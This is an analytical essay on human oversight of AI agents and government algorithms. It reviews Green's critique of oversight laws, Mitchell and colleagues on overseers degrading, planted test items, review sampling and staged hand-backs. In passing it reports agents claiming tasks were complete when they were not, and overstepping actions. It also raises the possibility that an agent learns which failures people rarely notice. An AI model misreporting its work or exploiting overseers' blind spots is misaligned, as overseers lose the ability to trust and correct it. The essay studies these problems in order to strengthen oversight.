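A law that requires human oversight can do harm if people are unable to provide it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if the decisions get "meaningful human review". Green focuses on people who decide individual cases, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a program's advice on releasing a defendant before trial.

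He argues that such policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies reassure the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or unjust algorithm. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with a person in charge.

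One reply is that the first flaw Green identifies depends on conditions that designers can change. Volunteers caught far more of an agent's unsafe requests when they had better evidence, though they still missed a quarter. An agency would have to measure how well overseers catch such requests in its own system, as Green asks.

Another reply comes from the wording of Article 14, which treats oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so on paper a human overseer does not excuse a faulty system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that the article requires *effective* oversight, which someone who rubber-stamps decisions does not provide. The paper contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, whose ban on certain decisions "based solely on automated processing" may seem to require only that a human take part.

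This answers Green only if regulators can tell effective oversight from ineffective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily do so. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a stop button works, but needs test cases and time to find out whether the overseer would notice a reason to press it.

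Green's objection also applies to automated reviewers. When a company advertises one, customers may become more willing to let agents run unattended, whether or not the reviewer is reliable. His demand for evidence before adoption is as reasonable for automated reviewers as for human ones.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that the work of overseeing makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer").

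They argue that a coding agent's user has too much to check. While trying to get a job done, the user must also judge the agent's plans, commands and results, which appear faster than anyone can properly read them, and begins to approve them by habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user's skills and knowledge of the project fresh, so the user becomes less able to spot a problem even when paying attention.

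Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident, easily skimmed summary than one that raises awkward questions. If the developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, training will favour the confident summary, which makes the next overseer less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice.

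This position paper reports no experiment of its own. There is good evidence that people miss more when they watch a reliable machine, but the evidence that experienced people lose skill is mixed, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show. Some of the research the authors cite is about people using AI to write essays rather than supervising an agent. To test the central claim, researchers would have to measure the same overseers before and after months of the work and compare them with people who did something else. The authors describe the feedback loop as potential and cite no deployed agent in which anyone has observed the whole sequence.

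They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points show that following an agent's actions is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also cite users who describe losing concentration, but these accounts don't show how common the problem is.

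Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, but argues that explanations can mislead and that no interface can give reviewers the rest or expertise they lack. It may underestimate tools that show effects instead of explanations. Seeing effects helped both the software reviewer Caper and the volunteers who judged an agent's requests.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown agents to be this reliable. They add that training on people's preferences cannot make agents reliable if those people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to accurate ones.

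They then propose six kinds of support for overseers.

| Kind of support | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what would change their mind |
| Decision design | The agent has clear limits on what it may do alone, and presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors, or tracks whether reviews are getting faster and refusals rarer |
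| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly work without AI and learn to notice their own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, do not profit from approving and have no output targets |

Most of these ideas come from earlier research, and some have evidence behind them. For strategic friction, the paper cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title states that such measures "can reduce overreliance on AI". A reported drawback is that users may dislike systems that do this. The evidence for breaks is older, going back to Mackworth's experiments. The paper reports no tests of the two ideas it presents as new, which are tracking whether overseers ask for more information when more is at stake, and checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident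 or easier to skim as its overseer tires.

### Practice without the machine

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to counter fading skills, but they report no measured effect. Research on skill fade is too mixed to establish how often people should practise.

What they should practise is clearer. An extra hour of hand flying would have given the Boeing 747 pilots practice in the skill they had retained best. A developer who supervises agents would probably gain more from hunting for bugs in unfamiliar code than from writing routine functions. Practice also has to vary, because drills on only a few familiar failures may not prepare people for new ones.

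Practising without AI on live work can harm the people it serves. If software helps a doctor find growths during colonoscopies, patients examined on days when the doctor practises without it get a worse examination. Recorded cases and simulators avoid this, though a doctor can't practise handling the camera on a recorded colonoscopy.

Unaided work can also reveal whether a skill is fading, but it takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detection rate as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 unaided examinations before it introduced the software and another 825 afterwards. The four Polish centres together had fewer than 825 in each period. A hospital is therefore unlikely to detect one doctor's decline from that doctor's detection rate. It would do better to test all its doctors on a fixed set of recorded cases.

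### Planted test items

Airport screeners must spot weapons that rarely appear. Their X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag and alert the screener afterwards if they missed it. Anthropic similarly planted dangerous commands among its testers' prompts.

A company can quickly find out whether a checker is still paying attention by planting dangerous requests among the real ones. A person who reviews 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, will see about one real danger in a five-day week, which reveals almost nothing about their catch rate. If the company plants two dangerous requests a day, it will have ten results by the end of the week. A careful checker with a 90% catch rate would stop about nine of them, and an inattentive one with a 27% catch rate would stop about three. With a pass mark of seven, the company would fail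 about one careful checker in 80 and pass about one inattentive checker in 180.

It is less certain that planting items makes people better at checking. It should help in principle, because it makes dangers about eleven times as common in this example and gives the checker feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers. But people who expect more dangers may refuse more harmless requests, so the company has to track false alarms too. Mitchell and colleagues give no figure for any improvement, and the two baggage-screening studies they cite, from 2005 and 2025, are about using planted images to measure screeners' performance.

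Planted items also test checkers only on dangers that somebody thought to plant. If the items all look alike, checkers may learn to recognise planted items rather than real dangers. Where software checks the same requests, the planted items should include dangers that the software lets through.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against employees. People might then concentrate on passing the test. Mitchell's team suggests treating a missed item as a sign that someone needs a break, a change of task or more training.

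### Choosing what people review

An organisation that can't review everything can review a random sample, the riskiest cases or a mix of both. A random sample, like the one in Christiano's coin-flip scheme, shows how often the software makes mistakes. Reviewing it prevents little harm directly, because almost every mistake falls outside the sample.

The sample has to be large. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find none dangerous, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is dangerous. This assumes the reviewers notice every dangerous approval. If they catch only 76%, they have to check almost 4,000 and find none dangerous to support the same claim. A company that samples its software's decisions should therefore also test its reviewers, for example by planting dangerous approvals in the sample.

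Concentrating human review on the riskiest cases can prevent more harm for the same effort, but only if the reviewers judge those cases well. In the MASAI trial, which reserved second readings for the riskiest mammograms, screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, although the software's prompts may explain much of the gain. The mammograms went to trained specialists who could take time over them. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, users approved nearly half of the overstepping actions that a model had referred to them.

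People may also find selective review more satisfying. When Faas and colleagues had people check an AI's grading, they preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes and settle borderline cases rather than go through every test. The researchers studied what people needed and preferred, so their findings don't show that selective checkers catch more errors.

### Taking turns with the machine

Adaptive automation is meant to keep operators practised and informed by varying how much of the work the machine does, either on a schedule or in response to how the operator is doing. For example, an operator might monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes every hour and leave them to the computer the rest of the time.

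The closest measured result comes from the 1993 flight simulation, in which people caught more failures when an automated routine's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. No one would make a safety system less reliable on purpose, but regularly switching people to manual control might also keep them from assuming the machine will work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They cite a 1996 study of adaptive task allocation by Parasuraman and others but don't report the size of its effect.

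Every switch also carries the risks of a hand-back. A system that responds to the operator's condition adds another risk. If it detects inattention and assigns more work, it may rouse a bored operator but overwhelm an exhausted one.

### Handing back in stages

When the situation allows, a machine can return control gradually. For example, a coding agent that reached a decision it could not make would first pause at a point where waiting does no harm. It would then show the user the current state of the project, what it had changed, why it had stopped and what could still go wrong. The user would read this, ask for more information if needed, and then decide.

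The best evidence for such a summary comes from the experiment in which volunteers given assembled evidence caught 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% for those given a conventional prompt. The volunteers with assembled evidence also raised more false alarms. The experiment tested the information but not the staged procedure. Stages can be hard to follow, as crews found in the A350 simulator when a newly woken pilot had to wait.

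The agent should not be the only author of the summary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes agents that reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's account against the raw record of its actions. Showing the facts before any recommendation may also help, since radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion often adopted it.

When action is needed within seconds, there is no time to proceed in stages. The Air France crew could not pause the aircraft to read a summary, so a machine in that situation has to keep people informed throughout.

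### Fewer and weightier approvals

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single actions. A plan gives them more to judge, including the aim, the order of the steps and perhaps whether another approach would be better. They also see it before any work has started, so rejecting it wastes little. Asking people to judge one plan instead of its sixty steps could therefore save time and lead to better decisions.

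Since many of these rejections may be about design, the 39% is not evidence that people catch more dangers this way. A plan may also omit the command that later does the damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone or something still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan, and software could do that between human decisions. Showing users fewer prompts did not by itself make them stricter in Yan's experiment.

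Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing related changes in batches and, for consequential steps, offering a choice between alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Batches suit edits that the user can undo, but an irreversible deletion needs its own decision. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris gives some support for offering a choice, because people who had left route-finding entirely to a program understood the situation less well when the program failed. A user who has to choose between deleting the branches on their own machine and deleting them on the shared server at least has to notice the difference.

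A company could test whether users scrutinize plans more carefully than single commands by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. It would have to count how many users in each group refused that step and how many refused harmless ones.
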